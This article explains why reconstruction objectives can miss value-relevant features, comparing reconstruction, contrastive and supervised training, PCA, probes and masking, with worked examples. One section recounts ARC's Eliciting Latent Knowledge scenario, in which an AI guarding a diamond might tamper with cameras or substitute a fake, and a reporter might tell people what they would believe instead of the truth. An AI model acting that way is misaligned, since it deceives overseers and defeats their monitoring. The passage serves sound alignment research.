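# Why reconstruction objectives miss value-relevant features, and when they do not

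## Training objectives, representations and value-relevant features

Machine-learning systems rarely act on raw data directly. A grey-scale camera image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, almost none of which means anything alone. A trained neural network converts this input into a representation, a vector of numbers that is usually much shorter. The part of the network that computes the representation is called the encoder. A model then predicts other quantities from the representation, for example to name an object, predict the next frame or choose an action.

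A network learns its representation during training, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a single number, the loss. The formula for the loss is the training objective, and it largely determines which differences between inputs the representation preserves. Many systems are trained to reproduce their input, because that needs no human labels. The worry is that a network with limited capacity will use it on whatever makes up most of the input, which need not be what people care about. This is a practical worry in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because people care about objects, other people and consequences, and seldom about pixels.

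### Three families of objective

A reconstruction objective rewards the network for reproducing its input, or hidden parts of it. A second network, the decoder, turns the representation back into an input, and the loss measures how far the copy lies from the original. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training inputs, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. The squared-error loss is then

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i)) \rVert^2 .$$

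The reconstruction loss compares each input with the copy decoded from its representation. It sums the squared differences between corresponding numbers, then averages over the training set. Copying would be trivial if the representation could be as large as the input, so designers either make it smaller or damage the input first. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) damaged the input in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their masked autoencoder (MAE) receives a quarter of an image's patches and predicts the pixels of the rest, with the squared error computed only on the hidden patches. After training, they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

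A joint-embedding objective has no decoder. It takes two views of the same thing, for instance two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, and trains the encoder to give both the same representation. Agreement alone has a useless perfect solution, as *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) points out: an encoder that outputs one constant vector for everything never disagrees with itself. A contrastive objective closes this loophole by also pushing the representations of different things apart. One widely used contrastive loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives amounts to

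$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_0], \qquad p_0 = \frac{w_0}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_K}, \qquad w_i = e^{s(u,v_i)/\tau} .$$

Here $u$ is the representation of one view, $v_0$ is that of its partner, and $v_1$ to $v_K$ are those of unrelated inputs, called negatives. The function $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors as the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the scores. The partner and each negative get a score $w_i$ that grows with their similarity to $u$, and the scores are scaled into shares that add up to one. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the partner's share, $p_0$, so it measures how well the network picks the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates. With three negatives, the constant encoder gives every candidate a share of one quarter, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. An encoder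 that gives the partner a share of 90% has a loss of about 0.11.

A task-driven objective names its target outright. The target $y_i$ can be a label, a reward or a human choice, and with $f$ for the whole network, encoder and final prediction step together, a simple version is

$$L_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - f(x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

This loss is the average squared error in predicting the target from each input. (When the target is a category, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct one.) The only change from the reconstruction loss is that the target is $y$ instead of $x$, so an error about a pixel that has no bearing on $y$ no longer adds to the loss.

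A rough count by van den Oord and colleagues shows how much this can matter. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a class label drawn from 1,024 categories contains 10 bits. A reconstruction loss penalizes errors in all of the image's information, regardless of its source.

The other two families also miss features, and the designer determines which ones, knowingly or not. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised learning as specifying in advance what is informative. In self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, the designer specifies what is uninformative by choosing the distortions that the representation should ignore. Joint-embedding methods may need particular care in choosing these distortions. If the two views differ in colour, the encoder learns to disregard colour, which is harmless when telling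 cats from dogs but a serious problem when a red glow is the sign of a hot stove. Labels have the same defect in a stronger form. Van den Oord and colleagues note that features learned from image classification tend to lack information about colour or number, which captioning needs but the classification task did not.

### Value-relevant features and alignment

A value-relevant feature is a property of the world that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, such as whether a pan is overheating. Nuisance variation is any difference between inputs that does not bear on the variable of interest. The distinction depends on the purpose. The pattern of the wallpaper is nuisance variation for a cooking robot but may be what matters most for a decorating robot.

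Alignment needs value-relevant features because a reward, a safety constraint or a monitor can only be a function of what the system represents. If an encoder $E$ gives a safe kitchen $x$ and a dangerous kitchen $x'$ the same representation, $E(x) = E(x')$, then $r(E(x)) = r(E(x'))$ for every function $r$. A second network with its own access to the input could still tell the kitchens apart, but only if its own representations of them differ.

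There is also reason to expect value-relevant features to be hard for reconstruction objectives to capture. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people's values are mostly a function of latent variables, which people infer rather than sense directly. People value trees, cars and other people, not photon counts. They want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not merely look happy. The pointers problem is to identify what in the world, or in another system's model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's head. Wentworth concedes that some may correspond to nothing, since a person can value the happiness of ghosts. A loss defined on sense data rewards capturing latent variables only so far as they improve accuracy on that data.

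*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difficulty with a scenario in which an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The AI's core component is a predictor, which uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge such footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, since it could not otherwise have predicted the footage, and they ask how to train a system to report that knowledge.

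The obvious method is to add an output, called the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Two quite different reporters would give the same correct answers to these questions. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal variables. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the footage would fool a person. ARC has described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

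The SmartVault scenario assumes that learning to predict has already led the model to represent the crucial fact. There is some evidence for this in language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before its outputs express it reliably. In the SmartVault, the assumption is plausible when tampering affects later frames. It is less plausible when a fake diamond looks right in every frame, because a model could predict all the footage correctly without representing the swap.

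### The ball that squared error gives up

Squared error sets the relative weight of each feature. For example, a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, might show a dark table and a white ball covering 4 pixels. The ball moves from frame to frame and the light in the room varies slightly, but the representation can record only the ball's position or the light level.

If the decoder draws bare table where the ball should be, it is wrong by 1 on each of 4 pixels, for a total squared error of 4 × 1² = 4. If it keeps the ball and ignores a brightness shift of 0.05, it is wrong by 0.05 on the other 4,092 pixels, for a total of 4,092 × 0.05² ≈ 10.2. Ignoring the brightness shift produces about two and a half times as much error, so training on squared error favors leaving out the ball first, even though a person watching a robot play table tennis would hardly notice the change in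 light.

The result depends on the ball and the room. If the brightness shift is below about 0.031, omitting the ball adds more reconstruction error than omitting the shift. At a shift of 0.05, a ball of 11 pixels would still be encoded. Rarity also makes a feature more likely to be dropped. If the ball appears in one frame out of ten, omitting it adds an average error of only 0.4 per frame. The error depends on a feature's size, contrast and frequency, regardless of its importance.

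The chapter *Representation Learning* in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) shows a camera image from a robotics task next to an autoencoder's reconstruction, which omits the ping-pong ball the task depended on. The same robot could interact successfully with larger objects, such as baseballs, which is consistent with larger objects contributing more to reconstruction error. This single picture, made with an autoencoder of limited capacity about a decade ago, establishes the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in larger models.

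The textbook calls what survives "salient". Under squared error on pixels, a cause of the image is salient only if it changes the brightness of many pixels, but a different loss makes other things salient. The chapter's second example is a network that predicts how a model of a human head looks from a given angle. When trained with squared error alone, it left out the ears, which are about as bright as the skin around them. When the loss also included a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones, the predictions included the ears, because their shape and position are easy to recognise.

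Salience can also help reconstruction objectives capture the relevant features. If the inputs form well-separated clusters and each cluster is one category, a model that describes the inputs well already separates the categories, and one labelled example of each is enough to name them. *Representation Learning* gives the general condition that the variable to be predicted should be among the most salient causes of the input. Where it is not, the chapter's two main remedies are to add a supervised signal to the unsupervised one or to use a much larger representation. Even a larger representation cannot feasibly store every cause, because an ordinary scene has too many.

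### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest reconstruction method, and the only one whose behaviour is easy to calculate by hand. It subtracts the average from the data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first $k$ directions gives the smallest squared error any linear method can reach with $k$ numbers. The variance explained is the share of the total squared variation that these directions reproduce. An autoencoder with a linear decoder, a squared-error loss and a representation smaller than the input learns the same space of directions.

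Applied to the table-tennis frames, PCA does worse by the ball than the earlier calculation suggests. Let the light move the whole frame up or down by 0.05, and let the ball sit in any one of 1,024 separate two-by-two blocks with equal probability. The light then accounts for a variance of about 10.2, all of it along one direction. The ball accounts for about 4, spread evenly over 1,023 directions at roughly 0.004 each. The first component explains 72% of the variance and contains nothing about where the ball is, and each further component adds almost nothing to the score. (A non-linear encoder can store the position in two numbers, so the handicap is partly peculiar to PCA.)

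*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, makes the same criticism of PCA on a network's internal activations, arguing that variance alone misses much of the information of interest, which depends on region or context. The survey adds that PCA's directions must be at right angles, while the underlying features often overlap.

Leaving the low-variance remainder out of the training target slightly reduced accuracy in one experiment. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder to predict only the 96 largest principal components of each patch. Its object recognition accuracy with a linear readout was 72.3%, down from 73.5% when it predicted all the pixels. Other researchers have tested the remainder's importance more directly by training classifiers on the high-variance and low-variance parts of images separately.

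### Three ways for a variable to be missing

When a system fails to account for something that matters, it may have lost that variable at any of three points, and each requires a very different remedy.

A value-relevant feature may be absent from the input. An ordinary camera does not record the temperature of a pan, so no training objective can teach a network to read it directly from the image. At best, the network can guess the temperature from things that correlate with it, such as how long the stove has been on.

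A value-relevant feature may be present in the input but missing from the representation because the training objective didn't lead the model to store it. For example, the ping-pong ball was in the camera image but not in the learned representation.

The encoder may instead have stored the feature in a form that is hard to read. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a contrastive model on recorded speech, then tested how well its representation could be used to identify the speech sound, out of 41. A linear readout was right 64.6% of the time. A readout with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on the labels from the start, so the representation contained information that the linear readout had missed. A linear readout of the same representation identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy, which shows that some variables can be easy to read linearly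 even when others are only partly accessible that way.

### Probes and fine-tuning

The readouts in the speech experiment are probes. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained on a frozen representation to test whether a variable can be read from it. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher runs the trained network on a set of inputs, collects the representations, trains a classifier to predict the variable from them, and measures the classifier's performance. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and compares it with a threshold.

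In principle, probes of different strength, together with a fresh model trained on the raw input, can locate the point of loss.

| Where the variable went missing | Fresh model on the raw input | Flexible probe | Linear probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the input | fails | fails | fails | another sensor |
| In the input, not stored | succeeds | fails | fails | another objective or more capacity |
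| Stored, hard to read | succeeds | succeeds | fails | a better readout or fine-tuning |

Real results are less clear-cut, and researchers most often overstate them when a linear probe fails. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls such a failure weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

A successful probe can also mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on representations from the language model ELMo. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the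 real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network's success on the real task reveals less about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling. Belinkov recommends no single baseline, but reports that a probe can decode a significant amount even from the features of networks with random weights, so an accuracy figure means little on its own.

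A probe also does not show that the network uses the information it stores. The probe is trained separately from the network, and in the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered with high accuracy properties that the network did not need for its task. Researchers test for use by intervening on the representation. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction and see whether behaviour changes, though unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because it may also be stored elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts probes for establishing that information is present, but lists evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among their inappropriate uses. Showing that information is present is enough for a monitor, which only has to detect something, but a claim about what guides the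 system's own choices also needs evidence that the system uses the information.

Fine-tuning goes further than probing by unfreezing some or all of the encoder and continuing to train it on labelled examples, so the representation itself changes. This usually improves accuracy but makes the diagnosis less clear, because a fully unfrozen encoder can learn features from the labels that it did not learn from the original objective. For the masked autoencoder, full fine-tuning gave 84.9% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but the same network trained on the labels from scratch reached 82.5%, so only the 2.4-point difference can be credited to reconstruction.

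Partial fine-tuning is more informative than linear probing. When Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last of the masked autoencoder's 24 encoder blocks, accuracy rose from the linear probe's 73.5% to 81.0%. The first 23 blocks had not changed, so the information the last block used was already present after reconstruction training, but was hard for a linear probe to read. MoCo v3, a contrastive model, scored higher than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe but lower when they tuned one or more blocks, by 2.6 points at four blocks. Which objective scores higher can therefore depend on how the experimenter reads the representation.

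## Recognising objects from the high-variance and low-variance parts of an image

The missing ping-pong ball was one failure of one autoencoder. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue more generally, in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, that reconstruction uses a network's capacity on the wrong parts of an image. They wanted to predict the category of the object in a picture. This is a limited proxy for what people care about, but it has large labelled test sets.

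### The projection experiment

In their main experiment, they used PCA rather than an autoencoder. They ran it on a whole set of images and made two filtered copies of the set. One copy kept only the directions with the most variance (the top subspace), and the other kept only those with the least (the bottom subspace). A filtered image is the same size as the original but has lost part of its content. They then trained a small image classifier, ResNet9, on each copy and tested it on new images filtered in the same way.

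On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories, the classifier reached 45% accuracy on the top subspace, which explained 90% of the variance, and 55% on the bottom subspace, which explained 20%. Accuracy was also higher on the bottom subspace for other datasets and at other levels of filtering, except when the images had no background.

The filtered images suggest why. *From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the top components of natural images capture colours while the bottom ones capture edges. The colour of a stretch of sky or grass affects many pixels together, so it accounts for a lot of variance, while the outline of a dog affects few. The copy made from the top components therefore looks like a badly blurred photograph, and the copy made from the bottom components looks more like a faint line drawing.

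The two percentages add up to more than 100 because directions with about a tenth of the variance were in both copies. The copies also contain very different numbers of directions. The variance of natural images falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so a few directions make up most of the top subspace and the bottom one includes nearly all the rest. The experiment shows that the many directions a narrow reconstruction model would drop are together more useful for recognition than the few it would keep. It does not show that any single low-variance direction is more informative about the object than a single high-variance one.

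The result could be different for another target. If overall colour lies mostly in the top components, a classifier trained to detect the red glow of a hot stove might well do better on the top copy.

### Weighing labels against pixels

To analyse the conflict, Balestriero and LeCun studied a linear model trained on a label and on reconstruction at once. Averaged over the training set, its loss is

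$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert y_i - W E x_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x_i - D E x_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

The encoder $E$, the decoder $D$ and the predictor $W$ are now all matrices. $W$ predicts the target from the $k$ numbers in the representation. $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term, the reconstruction loss.

At $\lambda = 0$ only the target matters, and if $k$ is at least the number of target values, the solution is ordinary least squares, the best linear prediction of the target from the input. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the target's influence vanishes and the solution becomes PCA.

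A two-feature example shows where the change happens. Suppose each input consists of a nuisance feature with variance 9 and an independent signal with variance 1. The target equals the signal, and the representation can store only one number.

If the model stores the nuisance, it has no information about the signal. It therefore makes an average squared error of 1 on the target and another 1 on the reconstruction, for a total of $1 + \lambda$. If it stores the signal, it predicts the target perfectly but cannot rebuild the nuisance, at a cost of $9\lambda$. Storing the signal is cheaper only when

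$$9\lambda < 1 + \lambda, \qquad \text{that is, when } \lambda < \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, storing the signal would give a loss of 9, and storing the nuisance would give a loss of 2. Storing a blend never gives a lower loss than storing the better of the two alone, so the model drops the signal entirely once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/8$.

The threshold falls as the nuisance variance increases. With a nuisance variance of 101, it is 1/100. The threshold also depends on the target's units. If the target's values were ten times larger, its squared error would be a hundred times larger, and the threshold would rise to 12.5. So $\lambda = 1$ doesn't give labels and pixels equal weight in any useful sense. The calculation isn't specific to pixels, and the same imbalance can arise when reconstructing a language model's internal activations.

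Balestriero and LeCun also measured how far the two objectives agree on real data. Their alignment measure is

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y\, U_k \rVert^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\, U \rVert^2}.$$

Each column of $Y$ is one image's label, written as zeros with a single 1 at the position of the right category. $Y^\top Y$ therefore has a 1 for each pair of images that share a category and a 0 for each pair that do not. Each column of $U$ lists the scores of all the images on one principal component, rescaled to length one, and $U_k$ keeps only the first $k$ columns. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. The result is the share of the category structure that the $k$ leading components carry, and it rises towards 1 as $k$ grows. In the two-feature case it is 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 2$. If the variances of the two features were swapped, it would already be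 1 at $k = 1$.

They computed the measure for seven datasets. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification agreed closely even when $k$ was only 20% of the number of input values. Agreement was lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, than on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in 10 categories, especially at small $k$. On TinyImageNet, agreement grew only in proportion to $k$, so a linear reconstruction model would need as many numbers as the image itself to guarantee that it keeps all the information needed to predict the labels.

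### Features that arrive late

This misalignment is the first of three reasons Balestriero and LeCun give for the weak features of reconstruction models. Another is that the models learn the useful features last. They trained autoencoders of several designs and tracked the reconstruction error along each direction of the data. The error in the high-variance subspace disappeared first, while the error in the low-variance subspace fell exponentially more slowly.

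The two-feature case illustrates the difference in speed. Suppose a single matrix, this time with room for both features, learns to copy its input by gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.01. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a feature by one minus 0.02 times its variance, which is 0.82 for the nuisance and 0.98 for the signal. After 35 steps, the error in the nuisance is below 0.1% of its starting size, but about half of the error in the signal remains. The total loss has by then fallen from 10 to about 0.24, so training would look almost finished to anyone watching the loss.

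Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why masked autoencoders need such long training. One such model's accuracy on ImageNet was still rising after 1,600 passes through the training set, long after its reconstructions had begun to look good.

### Equal reconstruction error, unequal accuracy

The remaining reason is that reconstruction error does not determine how useful a representation is. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, ten categories taken from ImageNet. The autoencoders in each pair were identical except that one was also trained to predict the image labels, using a linear classifier attached to its representation. Both reached the same reconstruction error, on the training images and on new ones. For a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. (The abstract of their conference poster gives the range as 60%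 to 86%.) The gap also appeared with a nonlinear probe, so it was not merely due to the limits of a linear one.

The experiment shows that an autoencoder can have good features and still reconstruct well, and that the loss barely depends on whether it has them. A developer therefore cannot pick the more useful of two models by comparing their reconstruction errors. Because the better autoencoder had learned from labels, the experiment does not show that reconstruction alone would ever find those features.

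Later work found cases in which a lower reconstruction error accompanied a worse representation. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, trained autoencoders on unmasked images and found that further training could lower the reconstruction error while reducing the accuracy of a linear probe. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs artificial data on which linear autoencoders reach a lower test error than nonlinear ones, although only the nonlinear ones recover the data's hidden factors.

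### Where the conflict is small or absent

A wide enough representation can keep every feature. In the two-feature case, a model that can store two numbers keeps both features, and its loss is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$. Balestriero and LeCun conclude the same about deep autoencoders, which explains why their label-guided models could classify well without reconstructing images any worse. They add that the necessary width grows with image resolution and background complexity. Width alone does not change the order in which a model learns features, so a wide model that stops training early may still lack the features needed to recognise objects.

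The theory also does not fully cover the networks people use. Balestriero and LeCun prove that their linear analysis carries over to a powerful nonlinear encoder throughout training if the decoder is linear. With a nonlinear decoder, the equivalence holds only at the start of training. After that, the network may find structure that PCA cannot, as with the artificial data just described. The proofs therefore do not rule out a large nonlinear model learning to recognise objects from pixels alone, and some later pixel-predicting models have done this well. Van Assel and colleagues have since compared reconstruction and joint-embedding objectives theoretically.

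For some tasks, the high-variance part is the right one to keep. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) repeated the projection experiment on lines of handwriting from six collections in five languages and found the reverse of the result for photographs. A network trained on the top subspace soon came close to its accuracy on the full images, while one trained on the bottom subspace got nearly every character wrong, no matter how much variance the subspace retained. A line of handwriting is little more than ink on a plain background, so the pen strokes are the main source of variance.

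They then used this to predict which training objective would work best. They trained the same encoder on real handwriting with six different objectives, froze it, and trained a small recurrent network to transcribe the text from its representations. The character error rate was 5.5% with the masked autoencoder and 8.7% with SimMIM, which also predicts hidden pixels. It was between 10.6% and 19.2% with the four joint-embedding models, even though one of them was trained with the transcriptions. When only a tenth of the labelled lines were used, the masked autoencoder's error rate was 8.8%, still lower than that of any joint-embedding model with all the lines. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the scripts were Latin, but the masked autoencoder had the lowest error rate in all six collections.

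Before choosing an objective, a developer with some labels can run the projection experiment on them to find out which part of the input holds the variable of interest.

### Why masking helps and Gaussian noise does not

The kind of damage matters when a reconstruction model works from a damaged input. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for linear models, additive Gaussian noise (an independent random amount added to every pixel) does not affect how well the representation predicts any target.

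The proof depends on the order in which the model picks directions. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds the same amount to the variance of every direction. A linear denoising model then ranks a direction of variance $v$ by the score

$$\frac{v^2}{v + \sigma^2},$$

and keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores. Whatever the noise level, this score is larger for larger $v$, so the order never changes. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the nuisance of variance 9 scores 8.1 and the signal of variance 1 scores 0.5. The noise does shrink the stored values by different amounts, but the layer that predicts the target can undo the shrinking. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, describe the same effect in another way: for a linear autoencoder, Gaussian noise amounts to a penalty on large weights.

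Masking favours different features because the model cannot use a hidden pixel to predict that same pixel. Suppose pixel A carries independent nuisance with variance 9, while pixels B and C both show the same signal, with variance 1. An ordinary autoencoder that can store only one number stores A, since losing A would add 9 to the expected squared error and losing the signal adds only 2. If the model must instead fill in pixels hidden at random, storing the signal lets it recover B exactly from C, or C from B, when one of them is hidden. Storing A never helps, because A is unrelated to B and C.

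Medina Moreira and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data, whose diagonal holds each pixel's own variance and whose other entries record how pairs of pixels vary together. For a model that stores the position of the input along one direction $r$ of length one, the part of the loss that rewards the choice of direction is

$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r, \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r,$$

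where $\rho$ is the share of pixels hidden. Masking removes the diagonal, and with it the reward for a pixel's own variance. In the three-pixel case with half the pixels hidden, the reward for A drops from 9 to 0, while the reward for the signal drops from 2 to 0.25, which is now the larger. (The masked loss also contains a term that penalises reliance on noisy pixels, which pushes the same way.)

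Medina Moreira and colleagues also prove that a linear masked autoencoder can recover a feature that PCA misses. In their data, the feature is spread thinly over many coordinates, some of which are much noisier than others. The masked autoencoder recovers it once the number of examples is a large enough multiple of the number of coordinates, but PCA fails at every fixed multiple. They calculate that both methods have the same threshold when all coordinates are equally noisy, so masking has an advantage here only because the noise is uneven. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues, 2026) identifies other kinds of structured data on which masked training provably outperforms PCA.

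Masking favours features that are visible in several places at once, whether or not anyone cares about them, so it does not help with a useful feature that appears in only one place. If pixel C did not exist, the signal would appear in B alone, and its masked reward would be zero, like the nuisance's. Similarly, when a small ball lies within one patch of a still image and that patch is hidden, the model cannot tell from the rest of the picture that the ball is there. Bizeul and colleagues point to this failure and to the opposite one, in which the hidden patch is so similar to its neighbours that the model can fill it in from colour and texture without recognising anything.

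Their remedy is to hide principal components instead of patches. Each component extends over the whole image, so hiding some of them rarely removes every trace of an object. They trained small masked autoencoders each way, tuning the amount hidden for the best accuracy. Hiding components raised linear-probe accuracy from 15.5% to 22.5% on TinyImageNet and from 78.6% to 95.5% on microscope images of blood cells. After full fine-tuning, the TinyImageNet gap shrank to 1.7 points and the blood-cell gap disappeared. Much of the benefit was therefore in features that the models could also have learned from labels.

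The best mask also depends on the dataset. When Balestriero and LeCun computed the change in alignment for different masks, hiding patches improved it on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor, with the largest gains for small representations. On a set of Arabic digits, which have no background and were already well aligned, every mask reduced alignment except those that hid single pixels. Their method can rule out a type of noise, such as Gaussian noise, without any knowledge of the task, but the task must be specified to determine whether a given mask will help or harm.

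## Predicting pixels compared with predicting embeddings

A narrow reconstruction model keeps the high-variance part of a photograph, which is less useful for recognising objects than the low-variance part. A joint-embedding model, which also learns without labels, doesn't necessarily keep anything better. Van Assel and colleagues compared the two objectives in linear models, where both have exact solutions. They found that the better choice depends on how large the variation irrelevant to the task is and how closely the augmentations imitate it. Augmentations are random changes to training inputs, such as cropping, recolouring, masking or added noise.

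### How each objective ranks a direction

Both linear models turn an augmented input into $k$ numbers. The reconstruction model has to rebuild the original input from these numbers, while the joint-embedding model has to produce matching numbers for two augmented copies of the same input. It can't do this by giving every input the same numbers, because over the whole training set the $k$ numbers must be uncorrelated with one another and each must have an average square of one.

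Let $v$ be the variance of the data along some direction, and $a$ the variance that the augmentations add along it. Each objective in effect scores every direction and keeps the $k$ highest:

$$s_{\text{rec}} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}}, \qquad\qquad s_{\text{JE}} = \frac{v}{v+a}.$$

If all values along a direction become ten times larger, $v$ and $a$ both grow a hundredfold. The reconstruction score $s_{\text{rec}}$ then becomes ten times larger, while the joint-embedding score $s_{\text{JE}}$ stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $v$. A faint outline can therefore outrank a bright background under joint embedding if the augmentations disturb the outline proportionally less.

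The directions that joint embedding keeps therefore depend on the augmentations. If the augmentations add the same variance in every direction, both scores rise with $v$, and joint embedding keeps the same high-variance directions as PCA. It has an advantage only when the augmentations add more variance to the nuisance than to the signal, relative to the variance each already has.

The same property can remove information people need, such as the red glow of a hot stove. Suppose colour has variance 4 and random recolouring adds 12, while shape has variance 1 and the augmentations add 1. Under reconstruction, colour scores 1 and shape scores 0.71, so a model that can store only one number stores colour. Under joint embedding, colour scores 0.25 and shape scores 0.5, so the model stores shape instead.

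### How closely the augmentations must match the noise

To find out when each objective discards the nuisance, Van Assel and colleagues divided the directions into signal, which contains everything relevant, and pure noise. Their augmentations have an ordinary part, which may disturb any direction, and a part that imitates the noise in the data. The second part is drawn at random from the same distribution as the data's noise, then multiplied by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ this part is zero, and at $\alpha = 1$ the augmentations add as much noise variance as the data already contain.

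Let $v_s$ and $a_s$ be the data variance and the ordinary augmentation variance on the signal directions, and $v_n$ and $a_n$ the same quantities on the noise directions. When all signal directions are alike and all noise directions are alike, a model with unlimited data keeps the signal and drops the noise if

$$\text{reconstruction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{v_n\,(v_s+a_s)}{v_s^2} - \frac{a_n}{v_n} - 1, \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \alpha^2 > \frac{a_s}{v_s} - \frac{a_n}{v_n}.$$

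Each condition requires the noise to score lower than the signal. The alignment needed for this grows roughly in proportion to the noise variance under reconstruction, but under joint embedding it cannot exceed $a_s/v_s$, however strong the noise is.

The thresholds below are for a signal variance of 1 and an augmentation variance of 1 on the signal directions and 0.1 on the noise directions.

| Noise variance | Reconstruction needs $\alpha^2$ above | Joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above |
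|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 (no alignment needed) | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 199 | 1.00 |

At a noise variance of 0.5, a reconstruction model discards the noise even without augmentations, but a joint-embedding model keeps it unless the augmentations resemble it closely enough. This is because each image's noise is fixed, so both augmented copies share it if the augmentations barely change it. At a noise variance of 4, a reconstruction model can discard the noise only if the augmentations add about seven times as much noise variance as the data contain, while a joint-embedding model needs slightly less than the data contain.

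More unlabelled data doesn't lower either threshold. Supervised learning has no such threshold, because with enough examples the same label appears with many different draws of the noise, and the model learns to ignore the noise.

Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which they compressed to 50 components before adding 50 components of noise. With weak noise, the reconstruction model recovered the signal under any augmentation. With noise variance a thousand times larger, it failed even with more data and strongly aligned augmentations. The joint-embedding model needed a minimum level of alignment in both cases but performed well under the stronger noise. They found the same pattern in measurements of gene activity in single cells.

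They therefore recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and little is known about suitable augmentations, and joint embedding when the irrelevant features are strong or good augmentations are available. This advice assumes that someone can tell which features are irrelevant. Camera position is irrelevant to naming an object but matters to a robot reaching for it, so the best objective for a dataset can depend on how the dataset will be used.

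### Training on corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues then tested three deep networks on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They corrupted the images with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur, at severities from 1 to 5. Each image kept the same corruption throughout training. The reconstruction model was a masked autoencoder. The joint-embedding models were DINO and BYOL, which train a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image.

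From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the average relative drop in linear-probe accuracy was 25.1% for the masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. On pixelated images, for example, the masked autoencoder's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%.

The direction of the result fits the theory, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. BYOL used a different type of network, so the cleaner comparison is between DINO and the masked autoencoder, which shared an architecture. Linear probes also tend to understate what a masked autoencoder has stored, so some of the extra information it seems to lose may still be present but harder to read.

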